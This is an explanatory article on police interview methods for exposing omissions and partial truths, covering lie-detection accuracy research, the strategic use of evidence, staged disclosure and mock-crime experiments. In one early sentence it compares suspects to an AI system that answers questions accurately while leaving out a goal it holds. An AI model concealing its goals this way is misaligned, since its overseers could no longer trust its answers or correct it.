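# Interrogation techniques for exposing withheld information and partial truths

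## What suspects hide and how interview methods are tested

Psychologists have spent several decades studying how well people can tell from a suspect's answers whether the suspect is lying. Part of that research deals with suspects who talk willingly and say much that is true but leave out what matters. Suppose a wallet disappears from a shop counter, and an officer later finds it, empty, in a bin outside. The police question a man who was in the shop. He agrees at once that he was there and says he came in shortly after two, looked at the magazines, bought a pen and left. All of this is true, but he leaves out that he picked up the wallet.

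A suspect's fingerprints are on a wallet, and he does not know that the police have found them. The fingerprints are held evidence, which is information the interviewer has without the suspect knowing it. If his account leaves out handling the wallet, that is a statement-evidence inconsistency, a term that covers both omitting what the held evidence concerns and contradicting it. The omission does not prove theft, because he may have picked the wallet up from the floor, put it back on the counter and forgotten about it. People who question an AI system about its goals face a similar difficulty, because the system can answer most questions accurately and still leave out the goal they are looking for.

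### Kinds of concealment

Hartwig (2005), in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, a doctoral thesis at Göteborg University, follows the psychologist Aldert Vrij in defining deception as a deliberate attempt, successful or not, to make someone else believe something the speaker considers untrue. By this definition, the man in the shop is deceiving the police if he leaves out the wallet on purpose, even if everything he says is true. A witness who misremembers the colour of a car is not deceiving anyone, because the mistake is not deliberate.

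He could deceive the officer in several ways. In an outright fabrication, he says he spent the afternoon at home watching a film with his sister. In an embedded lie, he describes his real visit but changes one part, saying he walked straight to the magazines when he had stopped at the counter. The account he actually gave is an omission lie, because every stated part is true but the missing part misleads. He is being evasive if the officer asks whether he touched anything on the counter and he replies that he was only in there for a minute, or that he cannot remember.

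A fabrication gives an investigator many details to check. The sister can confirm or deny the film, and the man has to keep the invented afternoon consistent each time he tells it. An embedded lie has one false detail among many true ones, which he can repeat without effort because he remembers them. An omission contains no false details. An evasive answer may be false only in what the man claims about his own memory, which no camera or receipt can refute. In the last three cases, checking his statements will mostly confirm them, so the investigator has to find what he withheld.

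How often people choose each kind is less settled. Hartwig cites research in which most lies were complete falsifications. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a 2022 review of the field by Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, states that liars more often embed their lies in largely true accounts. The two claims probably concern different situations. Many everyday lies are a sentence long, too short to include true details, whereas a suspect accounting for an afternoon can include many.

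### Why watching the suspect fails

A suspect's face and voice are weak guides to lying, so an interviewer can't rely on them when the words are mostly true. The largest body of evidence for this weakness comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or technical aids. They were right 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Accuracy was 50.5% with silent video, 53% with sound alone and 54% with both. In experiments that compared the two directly, people did worse with silent video than with a written transcript.

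Police officers sometimes argue that experience makes them better at detecting lies. In the studies that Hartwig reviewed, officers scored between 45% and 60%, much like everyone else. But nearly all of those officers had only watched recordings, whereas their job is to ask questions. Hartwig therefore let 30 criminal investigators, who averaged almost 22 years in the police, question student suspects however they liked about a staged sale of fake drugs. They judged 17 of the 30 suspects correctly (56.7%) and got the same score when they watched a colleague's interview on video. These results show no sign of a large skill, though 30 judgements are too few to rule out a modest one.

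Another objection is that students in a laboratory have little to lose. Hartwig summarises studies in which Vrij and his colleague Samantha Mann tested this with recordings of real cases. Officers who watched interviews with a man later convicted of murder were right 64% of the time, and officers in a further study of real suspects were right 65% of the time. When officers watched people appeal to the public for news of relatives they had killed, they did no better than chance. Higher stakes may make lies slightly easier to detect, but not reliably.

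One explanation for these poor results, described by Hartwig and Bond (2011) in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail?*, is that people hold a false stereotype of how liars behave. All over the world, people believe that liars avoid eye contact and fidget. If this were the only cause, teaching interviewers the correct signs would solve the problem. Strong evidence supports the other explanation, that there are hardly any correct signs to teach. In 2003, Bella DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 possible cues to lying. *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (2026) reports that nearly 75% of them had no relation to deception and most of the others were weak. On average, liars had a slightly higher voice and wider pupils, and they gave less detail. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) concludes that researchers have still not identified a reliable non-verbal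 cue, and that the popular theory of fleeting "micro-expressions" has no scientific support.

Relying on demeanour also puts honest people at risk. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo collected, viewers of silent video classed 54% of speakers as truthful when the speakers had no special reason to want to be believed, and 47% when they did. Innocent suspects have a strong reason to want to be believed, so they may look like liars.

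Verbal differences between liars and truth tellers are also faint in accounts that suspects give unprompted, according to Vrij and colleagues, so listening closely is not enough. In the mid-2000s researchers therefore began to design questions that would make the two groups answer differently. One result is the strategic use of evidence, in which the interviewer asks about matters the evidence bears on before revealing it.

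### Questioning for a confession and questioning for information

Interview methods differ in how much they rely on a suspect's demeanour. The Reid technique, set out in a widely used American police manual, aims at a confession. The investigator first holds a non-accusatory interview and, if the suspect's behaviour suggests he is probably guilty, begins a nine-step interrogation. As Hartwig describes it, the investigator says he is certain of the suspect's guilt, cuts short denials and offers a moral excuse for the crime. He then asks the suspect to choose between two explanations that both admit guilt, such as having spent stolen money on drink or having needed it for his family. The manual permits deception, including the use of a folder of blank paper that looks like a case file. The PEACE model, which British police adopted in the 1990s after coercive questioning had led to false confessions,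 aims at a full account. Its letters stand for planning and preparation, engage and explain, account and clarification, closure, and evaluation. The interviewer prepares from the case file, explains the purpose of the interview, lets the suspect talk without interruption and only then raises contradictions.

The Reid procedure is weak at its start because the investigator decides whom to accuse by judging demeanour. Hartwig cites a Swedish study of convicted murderers and sexual offenders in which those who remembered a respectful interviewer had more often admitted the crime, and those who remembered a domineering one had more often denied it. This is evidence against the claim, made by supporters of confrontation, that polite interviewers get fewer confessions. But it is only a correlation, and some interviewers may have turned harsh because the suspect was denying everything. A confrontational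 interviewer who opens with the fingerprints also tells the man in the shop what his story must explain.

### How a mock-crime experiment runs

To compare methods like these, researchers need to know for certain who is lying, and in real cases they seldom do. In a field study of real suspects, a technique called Scientific Content Analysis was reported to be about 85% accurate. Vrij and colleagues point out that nobody knew whether most of those suspects had lied, and laboratory tests have since found no evidence that the technique works. In a mock-crime experiment, researchers know who is guilty because they assign volunteers to commit a staged offence or do something innocent, and then interview them.

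One of Hartwig's experiments closely resembles the case of the wallet. She sent students to a shop, where the guilty ones stole money from a briefcase and the innocent ones ran an errand that required them to touch it. The evidence consisted of witness reports that the suspect had been in the shop and fingerprints on the briefcase. It was true of both groups, so an interviewer could not tell them apart by the evidence alone. The interviewer first asked for a free account, then asked specifically whether the suspect had been in the shop and whether he or she had seen or touched the briefcase. Other students watched the recordings and judged who was lying.

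Other experiments use different offences and kinds of pressure. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (2016), guilty volunteers received the key to a seminar room, imagined they had found it by chance, slipped in and took a wallet from a table. The researchers interviewed them twice, in different weeks, to compare the two accounts. In *Police suspect interviews with autistic adults* (2023), the researchers told volunteers that the police probably had some evidence against them and gave them ten minutes to prepare. Anyone who convinced the interviewer of their innocence was to enter a draw for £50 in vouchers, though the researchers eventually entered everyone. The interviewer did not know who was guilty, so could not deliberately press guilty volunteers harder.

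Small differences in the instructions determine what kind of lie a study tests. In *Nonverbal cues to deception* (2024), a study conducted in China, truth tellers played poker in a room where money later went missing from a wallet. The liars took the money, never played poker, and then read a description of the game, which gave them a false story to tell. The thieves in Hartwig's study had been in the shop and could describe most of their visit truthfully, so her design more closely resembles the case of a suspect who leaves things out.

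Researchers know for certain who is guilty in a laboratory experiment, but the conditions are less realistic than in a police interview. Most participants are student volunteers, and the worst they face is losing a small prize. The experimenter has also made sure that the evidence is correct, whereas a detective's witness may have mistaken someone else for the suspect. A technique that fails under these easy conditions is unlikely to work in a police station, but one that succeeds still needs to be tested there.

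### What the experiments measure

The most common measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. It can mislead when the numbers of liars and truth tellers differ. If 90 of 100 suspects are truthful, an observer who believes everyone is right 90% of the time but catches no liars. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the observer's accuracy on liars and on truth tellers. The same observer scores 0% on liars and 100% on truth tellers, which averages to 50%, the level expected by chance. Bond and DePaulo calculated their 54% this way, by averaging 47% for lies and 61% for truths.

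A second measure describes how far the two groups differ on some feature of their answers, such as the number of times they contradict the evidence. The effect size d is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

If liars contradict the evidence three times on average and truth tellers once, with a standard deviation of two, then d is 1. Bond and DePaulo quote benchmarks from a survey of 474 lines of research in social psychology, in which 0.20 counts as small, 0.40 as medium and 0.60 as large. Even with a large effect, an interviewer will misjudge many people. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, and the interviewer calls everyone beyond the midpoint between the two averages a liar, the interviewer will be right about 58% of the time with a d of 0.4, 69%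 with a d of 1 and 84% with a d of 2.

It also matters which standard deviation the researchers divided by. Bond and DePaulo found a d of about 0.40 for the same judgements that were 54% correct, because they divided by the standard deviation among judges, which is small because judges all perform at a similar level. The conversion above does not apply to this kind of d. Levine (2019) complains in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection* that researchers choose between such figures to suit their argument. It is correct to call 54% poor, and also correct to report that it differs from chance at p < 0.00001. The p-value is so small because there were so many judgements, and it does not make any single judgement trustworthy.

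Some experiments measure how much the interviewer learned. In *Interviewing Suspects in Denial*, May, Granhag and Tekin (2017) had 88 volunteers imagine belonging to a criminal group and prepare an attack in three phases, one of which involved collecting a locker code from an accomplice. The researchers excluded one recruit who confessed to everything at the first opportunity, and compared three ways of disclosing evidence by how much new critical information the suspects revealed. This measure suits lies of omission particularly well, because an observer can correctly judge that a suspect is lying and still not know what the suspect is withholding.

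## How the strategic use of evidence is meant to work

After her thesis, Hartwig and Pär Anders Granhag, a psychologist at the University of Gothenburg, set out a theory of how suspects decide what to say. It explains why the strategic use of evidence (SUE) should lead liars to contradict the evidence, while truth tellers mostly do not.

### From what the suspect believes to what he says

According to the theory, a suspect first forms a belief about what the interviewer knows. That belief shapes his counter-interrogation strategy, which is his plan for what to admit, avoid and deny so as to be believed. The plan then shapes what he says.

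Suppose the man from the shop did steal the wallet. If he thinks the police know only that he was in the shop, he will admit the visit and leave out the wallet. If he thinks they have his fingerprints, he will admit touching it and give an innocent reason. As *Interviewing Suspects in Denial* explains, a guilty suspect sees no point in withholding what the interviewer already knows. His account depends on what he thinks the police know, so the interviewer can influence it by controlling what the suspect learns about the evidence.

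May (2017), in *Eliciting Information from Sources and Suspects*, describes how a suspect might form his belief about what the police know. He starts with a guess, perhaps that they know a great deal. He works out what would follow if he were right, such as the police knowing about the wallet, and listens for signs of it. If the officer asks only about magazines and pens, he may decide that the police know very little. May also expects him to keep comparing how the interview is going with how he wants it to end, and to change his plan if it seems to be failing.

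The theory applies to suspects whose aims conflict. A thief who wants to be believed has to talk, but he also wants to hide the theft, so he has to leave something out. Someone who mainly wants to clear his conscience will confess without any special technique, and someone who cares only about hiding the facts can refuse to answer.

Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Interrogation*, add that the interviewer should consider the suspect's perspective beforehand, estimating what evidence he thinks the police have, which strategy he will choose as a result, and what he will then say. They point out that suspects also try to predict the interviewer's tactics. A suspect who has read about SUE may take any specific question as a hint that evidence exists.

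### Why innocent suspects talk and guilty ones hold back

Innocent and guilty suspects both want the interviewer to believe them, but they fear different things. An innocent suspect's main risk is that the interviewer never gets an accurate account of what happened, while a guilty suspect's is that the interviewer learns more than she already knows. Luke and Granhag (2022) argue in *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* that the innocent suspect's risk gives him a clear reason to tell everything.

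Innocent people also tend to be overconfident. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues link their openness to a belief that the world is fair and that honest people get the trust they deserve. They also link it to the illusion of transparency, the tendency to overestimate how easily others can see what we think and feel. They cite Saul Kassin and Rebecca Norwick's finding that innocent suspects were more likely than guilty ones to give up their right to silence. Many explained that they had nothing to hide.

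A guilty suspect can avoid the subject or deny what he did when the officer asks, and which he does depends largely on the question. An open question such as "What did you do in the shop?" lets him avoid the subject, and nobody can prove that he meant his answer to be complete. If the officer asks whether he touched a wallet, he has to admit it, deny it or visibly dodge the question. Direct questions are therefore essential against lies of omission, because a suspect who has left something out may then make a false statement about it.

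Vrij and colleagues add that a guilty suspect tends to keep his whole story short, so that investigators have less to check.

These are only tendencies, and Vrij and colleagues state that truth tellers, too, never report everything they know in their first account. They may misjudge how much detail the interviewer wants, lack the motivation to give it, or fail to remember it without help. Some innocent suspects also have something to hide. The man may have gone to the shop after telling his employer he was ill, or he may be protecting a friend. According to the theory, he will then avoid and deny much as a thief would, because his strategy depends on having something to conceal, whether or not he committed this crime.

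### Planning the interview and closing off explanations

In the strategic use of evidence (SUE), the interviewer begins with the case file. The technique requires at least one piece of independent evidence, which should suggest wrongdoing without proving it. A suspect's fingerprints on an emptied wallet are suitable because an honest person could have left them there. If a camera had filmed him emptying the wallet, the police would not need contradictions in his account to show that he was lying.

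She then lists the honest ways in which the evidence could have come about and prepares questions that test each one without mentioning the evidence. For the wallet, her list might look like this:

| Innocent explanation for the fingerprints | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| He picked the wallet up from the floor and put it on the counter | Did you find anything in the shop, or hand anything in? |
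| He moved it aside to pay for his pen | What was on the counter when you paid? Did you touch any of it? |
| He found it in the bin after someone else had emptied it | Where did you go when you left? Did you stop at the bin or take anything out of it? |
| He knows the owner and handled it on another day | Did you know anyone in the shop? Have you handled anything of theirs recently? |

The interview opens with a free account. The officer asks the man to describe everything he did from the time he reached the shop until he got home, and she does not interrupt. If he leaves out the wallet, she asks him to go through the time at the counter again in more detail. She asks the specific questions in the table only after this. Researchers call this order a funnel because the questions start broad and become narrower.

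If the man says he picked the wallet up from the floor, he has explained the fingerprints without knowing that the police have them, and the officer can check his story with the shop assistant. If he says he found nothing, touched nothing on the counter, did not stop at the bin and knew nobody there, he has ruled out every explanation on the officer's list and cannot use any of them later without changing his account.

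Questions can give the evidence away, however. Luke and Granhag suspect that some of their volunteers inferred from focused questions alone that the interviewer knew something. In an example about a liquor store robbery, Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues recommend asking the suspect whether he was near the store at seven and whether he went in, then ending the funnel by describing the robber's jacket and asking if it sounds familiar. The last question reveals part of a witness statement, so it would fit better in the disclosure stage. An officer could make her interest less obvious by asking equally detailed questions about the magazines, the pen and other matters on which she has no evidence.

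### The evidence framing matrix

After the questions, the officer reveals the evidence. She can do this in stages, because she can describe the same piece of evidence truthfully in several ways. Granhag and colleagues devised the evidence framing matrix in 2013 to order these descriptions along two axes. One is the strength of the source she cites, from "we have information" to a specific source such as a camera recording. The other is how much detail she gives, from the general area to the exact place, time and action.

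Vrij and colleagues give an example from each end of the scale. At the vague end, the interviewer says she has information that the suspect recently visited the central station. At the specific end, she says that cameras filmed him collecting a package from a deposit box there, and she gives the floor, date and time. The fingerprints on the wallet could fill all four cells:

| | Little detail | Much detail |
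|---|---|---|
| **Weak source** | We have information that you touched something belonging to another customer. | We have information that you handled the brown wallet we found in the bin. |
| **Strong source** | We have fingerprints showing that you touched something belonging to another customer. | Your fingerprints are on the brown wallet we found in the bin. |

The recommended order starts with a vague statement of the evidence that doesn't name its source and ends with a detailed statement that does. In between, the interviewer can either add detail first or name the source first. Luke and Granhag's interviewers added detail first. They told a suspect they had information that he had touched a certain object, and then mentioned fingerprints.

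At each step a liar has to decide how much to concede. When he hears that he touched something belonging to another customer, he might say he moved a bag that was in his way. This fits what he has just heard but not what the officer reveals next, so he has to change his story again. These shifts in his own account during questioning, typically made to fit newly revealed evidence, are within-statement inconsistencies. If the officer had begun with the most specific description, the liar would have needed to change his story only once. An honest man who had forgotten the wallet might remember it after the first vague description, and he would then give the later details before she revealed them.

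Some evidence is already so weak and vague that the interviewer has no gentler way to introduce it. For example, the police may have only an anonymous caller who thought she saw the suspect somewhere in the neighbourhood. The interviewer can make a description less specific than the evidence, but making it more specific would be a bluff.

### The same case with early and with late disclosure

Suppose the officer opens by telling the thief that his fingerprints are on the wallet. The thief says he noticed a wallet on the floor near the magazines, put it on the counter, bought his pen and left. He was there, he handled the wallet and he bought a pen, but he is lying about finding the wallet on the floor and leaving it on the counter. Nothing the police hold contradicts those lies. He has built a partial truth around the evidence, and his story also explains how someone else could have stolen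 the wallet from the counter.

Some of Luke and Granhag's volunteers reported thinking this way. One had planned to deny everything, but when he heard about his fingerprints, he decided to admit being at the scene "for innocent and random reasons".

Early disclosure also harms an innocent man who really picked the wallet up from the floor. He tells the same story as the thief, and because he heard about the fingerprints first, the officer cannot tell whether he remembers picking up the wallet or invented the story to explain them. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues add that early confrontation can make an innocent suspect too anxious to explain himself clearly.

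Now suppose the officer keeps the fingerprints back. The thief describes the magazines and the pen. When she asks what was on the counter, he says he did not notice. When she asks whether he found or touched anything that was not his, he says no, and he says he walked straight past the bin. These answers already contradict the evidence. She then reveals the fingerprints in steps and asks him to explain them. He may still say that he picked the wallet up from the floor, but he has just told her that he found nothing. An innocent man who remembers picking it up is likely to say so when she asks if he found anything, and his answer counts in his favour because he did not know what evidence she had.

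A guilty suspect can still invent an explanation when the interviewer discloses evidence late. In the robbery example, the suspect first says that he went to the cinema in New York and was asleep at home by the time of the crime. When the interviewer shows that a camera recorded him in Jersey City, the suspect suggests that the date on the recording is wrong. Told that his fingerprints are on a cartridge case found outside the victim's house, he says he now remembers a trip to Jersey City. He claims that a friend with a gun shop had given him some shells and that he threw one away as he drove past the house. This story covers all the evidence, but it conflicts with what he said before. If he had known about the recording and the fingerprints from the start, he could have told this story first.

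### Moving a suspect towards telling more

In the original form of SUE, contradictions mainly help the interviewer judge whether the suspect is lying. In the shift-of-strategy approach, she uses them to get him to tell her things she does not know. This approach developed from an earlier version called SUE-Confrontation, and Granhag and Luke gave it its present name in 2018.

Suppose the police also have a witness who saw the man at the bin, but do not know what he did with the money. The officer first asks about the wallet. The man denies touching it, so she tells him about the fingerprints and asks him to explain them. She then asks about the bin. He says he did not stop there, and she tells him about the witness. Then she asks what he did next, which she has no evidence about.

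By now he has twice denied something she already knew, and he may have noticed that she asks first and reveals her evidence later. When she asks about the rest of the afternoon, he is likely to overestimate what she knows and assume she has evidence about that too, although she has not claimed to. Another denial looks risky, so he says he went into the betting shop across the road, where he often goes on a Friday. He thinks the police already know this and that he is giving an innocent reason for it, but it is new to them, and they can now ask the betting shop how much he spent.

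The strategic use of evidence does not require a confession, but the suspect must still believe that he can appear innocent. If he decides that the interviewer will never believe him, he gains nothing by talking further and may stop. Luke and Granhag therefore tell interviewers not to accuse him of lying and to ask for an explanation in a neutral tone. When his answer fits the evidence, the interviewer tells him so, which shows him that openness helps his credibility.

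Interviewers must also decide how often to challenge a suspect. Letting small omissions pass may teach him that withholding works, but pointing out every one may make him feel that he has already lost. Luke and Granhag did not know which risk was greater, so they tested both an interviewer who challenged every inconsistency immediately and one who challenged only serious ones, such as denying having been at the scene.

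Another difficulty is that revealing new facts can both help and harm the suspect. David Neequaye and Timothy Luke predict that when revealing a fact could greatly improve a suspect's credibility but also greatly incriminate him, he will tell either a great deal or almost nothing. If they are right, the approach will make some suspects more open and others more stubborn, so the average result will not describe either group well.

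The approach requires a suspect who is willing to talk and wants to appear innocent, and an interviewer with real evidence about part of what he did. Bluffing is not an adequate substitute. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* cites research in which fabricated evidence made guilty suspects less likely to confess and was linked to false confessions by innocent ones. Guilty suspects often know enough about the crime to recognise a false claim. If the officer told the thief that a camera had filmed him, and he knew the shop had no cameras, he would conclude that she was short of evidence.

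Lina Nyström, who tested the approach in her doctoral thesis *Changing the Game*, notes that only one laboratory experiment had supported it before her own. The University of Gothenburg's summary of the thesis, *Strategic presentation of evidence makes criminal suspects reveal more information*, quotes her as saying that interviewers should never lie about evidence. The approach follows that rule, but it relies on the suspect wrongly believing that the officer knows what he did after he left the bin. By the definition of deception Hartwig uses, an officer who sets out to create this belief is deceiving him, even if everything she tells him is true. This seems less dangerous than a bluff, because an innocent suspect does not have to explain evidence that never existed.

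### How much a contradiction is worth

Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues describe statement-evidence inconsistencies as signs of deception, but they also call inconsistency a normal feature of memory. May is more cautious and advises interviewers not to settle on a reason for an inconsistency during the interview, since it could come from lying, misremembering or suggestion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much difference this makes:

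posterior odds = prior odds × P(contradiction if concealing) / P(contradiction if honest)

The prior odds are the odds before the interview that the man is concealing something about the wallet, and the posterior odds are those odds after he has contradicted the evidence. P(contradiction if concealing) is the probability that someone who is concealing something would contradict the evidence, and P(contradiction if honest) is the probability that an honest person would. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If it is 1, the contradiction doesn't change the odds.

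The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from any study. The officer thinks there is a 20% chance that the man is concealing something, so the prior odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. She expects 60% of people who are concealing something to contradict the fingerprints, and 10% of honest people. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.10 = 6, and the posterior odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60%. The contradiction has raised her estimate from 20% to 60%, which still leaves a 40% chance that he is honest.

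Now suppose that three weeks ago he only nudged the wallet aside while paying. Perhaps 30% of innocent people would have forgotten this and would deny touching it. A thief would still deny it 60% of the time, so the likelihood ratio falls to 0.60 ÷ 0.30 = 2, and the same contradiction raises her estimate only to 33%. The denial is weaker evidence because more innocent people would make it.

Early disclosure makes a contradiction weaker evidence of concealment, because a thief who has heard about the fingerprints will seldom contradict them. If only 15% of people concealing something contradict the evidence, and 10% of honest people still do, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The table compares the three cases, each with a prior probability of 20%, and includes the updated probability if the man does not contradict the evidence.

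| Illustrative case | P(contradiction if concealing) | P(contradiction if honest) | Chance of concealment after a contradiction | Chance of concealment after no contradiction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Late disclosure, memorable event | 0.60 | 0.10 | 60% | 10% |
| Late disclosure, event easy to forget | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% | 12.5% |
| Early disclosure, memorable event | 0.15 | 0.10 | 27% | 19% |

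The last column shows how early disclosure harms an innocent man. The officer's suspicion halves if he gives an account that fits the fingerprints before he hears about them, but hardly changes if he gives the same account afterwards.

An officer can improve the likelihood ratio by choosing evidence about events that people remember and by asking specific questions soon afterwards. Leaving the wallet out of a free account is weak evidence, because honest people leave out a lot. Denying it in reply to a direct question is usually stronger evidence. But she should not simply multiply the ratios for several contradictions, because they may have the same cause. An honest man who has completely forgotten the wallet will say that he did not see it, touch it or move it, and these three contradictions together are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

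A suspect can also change his story honestly after the evidence is disclosed. Hearing about the fingerprints may remind him of moving the wallet, or may persuade him that he remembers moving it when he does not. This is one reason Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues advise interviewers to always let a suspect explain an inconsistency.

The evidence may also be wrong. If the witness at the bin saw a different man, an honest suspect will contradict her by telling the truth. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* notes that earlier research had not examined what happens when interviewers unknowingly present false information. Mock-crime experiments avoid such errors, and researchers usually interview the volunteers soon afterwards, so honest volunteers have few reasons to contradict the evidence. A likelihood ratio from these experiments will therefore probably be too high for a police interview held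 weeks after the event.

Even a high ratio supports only the conclusion that the man is concealing something about the wallet. He may have stolen it, or he may have seen his brother steal it. The officer needs further evidence or a fuller account from the man to find out which.

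## Mock-crime experiments on when to reveal the evidence

Since the mid-2000s, researchers have used mock-crime experiments to test whether the strategic use of evidence (SUE) leads guilty suspects to contradict the evidence and whether it gets them to reveal new information. The results strongly support the prediction about contradictions but only partly support the one about new information.

### Early against late disclosure

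In the experiment with the briefcase in the shop, Hartwig had interviewers tell some suspects about the witness reports and fingerprints at the start of the interview, and others only at the end.

Observers who watched late-disclosure interviews judged 61.7% of the suspects correctly, compared with 42.9% for those who watched early-disclosure interviews. Hartwig reports these figures in the abstract of her thesis, based on 58 suspects and 116 observers. In her summary chapter, she reports 60.9% and 42.2%, based on 64 suspects and 128 observers. The gap is nearly 19 percentage points in both versions. With about 60 observers in each group, chance alone could easily have put early-disclosure accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing.

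Late disclosure mainly helped observers recognise lies. They identified 67.6% of the lies but only 53.8% of the truthful statements.

The suspects behaved as the theory predicts. When they heard the evidence first, liars and truth tellers were equally likely to mention the facts it concerned, and both rarely contradicted it. When they heard it last, liars left out more of these facts than truth tellers did and, when the interviewer asked specific questions, contradicted the evidence more often. The more a suspect left out or contradicted, the more likely observers were to call him a liar.

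### Training interviewers

Observers can use only the contradictions that an interviewer brings out. In her next experiment, Hartwig tested whether police trainees could learn to bring them out. Eighty-two trainees each interviewed one suspect about a similar staged theft. Half had first taken a course of about three hours, where they learned to find the incriminating facts in a case file, plan questions about them and hold the facts back until the end. If someone had seen the suspect's car near the scene, for example, the trainees were to ask whether he had a car, what it looked like and where he had driven it that day. They practised on each other several times. The course did not cover gaze, fidgeting or other supposed signs of lying. The untrained half questioned their suspects however they liked.

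| Interviewers | Liars judged correctly | Truth tellers judged correctly | All suspects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained | 85.7% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| Untrained | 55.0% | 57.1% | 56.1% |

These percentages mean that 35 of the 41 trained interviewers were right, compared with 23 of the 41 untrained ones. With so few interviews, the long-run accuracy of trained interviewers could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 93%.

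Liars contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them, but truth tellers did not. Trained interviewers also tended to judge suspects by how much they had contradicted the evidence, while untrained interviewers did not. The experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from asking better questions and how much from knowing what to listen for. It also compared the course only with no course, so some of the gain might have come from any lesson that made the trainees read the file closely and plan their questions.

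Hartwig then asked the same suspects how they had tried to appear truthful. Among the liars, 60.5% had chosen a strategy before the interview, compared with 37.5% of the truth tellers. Some liars tried to give a detailed story, some tried to give a consistent one, and some tried to avoid saying anything false. Truth tellers most often said they had simply described what happened. These answers fit the theory that guilty suspects manage information and innocent ones mostly do not.

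The liars did not realise how badly they were doing. About 42% of those who faced a trained interviewer thought they had convinced her, but only 14.3% had. Truth tellers were too confident when they faced an untrained interviewer, with 81% thinking they had convinced her when 57.1% had.

Luke, Hartwig and Joseph (2016), in *Training in the Strategic Use of Evidence technique*, reported a similar test with American law enforcement officers. According to Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues, trained officers were 65% accurate and untrained officers 43%. They also report Luke and colleagues' explanation for why the trained Americans did worse than the trained Swedes. Many of the Americans were experienced professionals who may already have had their own way of interviewing, and novices may be easier to teach.

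This can explain only part of the difference, because the untrained Americans also scored 13 points below the untrained Swedes. Something else, such as the staged crime or the suspects, may have made the American interviews harder to judge for everyone. Training added 22 points in the United States and 29 in Sweden, so its benefit was fairly similar in the two experiments, even though the trained Americans were less accurate than the trained Swedes.

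### Revealing the evidence in steps

Granhag, Stromwall and colleagues (2013), in *Eliciting Cues to Deception by Tactical Disclosure of Evidence*, compared early, late and stepwise disclosure. They randomly assigned 195 volunteers to be guilty or innocent of a mock theft and to face one of the three kinds of interview, which made six groups of 32 or 33 people. In the stepwise interviews, interviewers followed the evidence framing matrix, moving from weak, vague descriptions of the evidence to strong, precise ones.

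Stepwise disclosure produced the largest differences between guilty and innocent suspects. A single late disclosure produced smaller but still significant differences. The advantage of stepwise disclosure was clearest for statement-evidence inconsistencies, which is a little surprising because it should mainly produce within-statement inconsistencies. One possible reason is that a liar who concedes a little at each step makes a new claim each time, which the next piece of evidence can contradict.

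*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) pools the experiments on timing and updates a 2014 meta-analysis by Hartwig, Granhag and Luke. It concludes that guilty suspects contradict the evidence more often than innocent ones, and that they do so more after late or gradual disclosure than after early disclosure. The reviewers also saw signs of small-study effects, with smaller experiments tending to report larger effects. This can happen when small experiments with weak results stay unpublished, and it makes the pooled average too high. The reviewers therefore advise considerable caution about the size of some effects.

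*The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* quotes another estimate, by Laure Brimbal and Timothy Luke. When interviewers used SUE, guilty and innocent suspects differed in how consistent their statements were with the evidence (d = 1.83, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.32). If the scores followed bell curves, this difference would correspond to judging about 82% of suspects correctly (range 75% to 88%).

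The American officers' 65% is well below that range. The calculation assumes an ideal interviewer who notices every contradiction and ignores everything else, but real interviewers also respond to a suspect's manner. It also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but most innocent suspects contradict the evidence rarely or never. An effect size for contradictions therefore shows how much information an interview contains, while a training study shows how much of it interviewers use.

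A more recent experiment supports the effect of timing. Polman, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies*, interviewed 101 volunteers by video call after each had played a suspect guilty of theft. Late disclosure led to more statement-evidence and within-statement inconsistencies than early disclosure. They also varied the strength of the evidence and found no clear effect, but this is only weak evidence that strength doesn't matter, because volunteers did not consistently see the stronger evidence as stronger.

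Late disclosure is useful only if it does not also make innocent suspects contradict the evidence more often. The experiments by Hartwig and by Granhag and colleagues could test this because they included innocent suspects, which the experiment by Polman and colleagues did not.

### Obtaining new information

A detective with good fingerprint evidence may care less about proving that a suspect lied than about finding out where the stolen money went. Experiments on how to draw out such new information use a mock crime with several phases. The interviewer has evidence about the earlier phases but not the last, and the researchers measure how much the suspect reveals about that last phase.

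Tekin, Granhag and colleagues, in *Interviewing strategically to elicit admissions from guilty suspects*, asked 90 volunteers to imagine belonging to an activist group that was planning to sabotage a company. The volunteers met an accomplice who gave them an electronic key, which they used to enter an office and e-mail a secret file from a laptop. Then they collected an envelope from a library and a box of documents from a lecture room, and left everything under a sofa in the basement. The interviewers had evidence about the meeting and the office, but not about what followed.

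Thirty suspects had a confrontational interview. The interviewer asked about the meeting, then told the suspect which evidence he had left out or contradicted. She warned him that withholding information was serious and moved on without letting him explain. She did the same for the office, then asked an open question about what he did next. Another 30 suspects heard all the evidence at the start. The interviewer told the last 30 only that she had information placing them on the top floor, and asked only about what they did afterwards.

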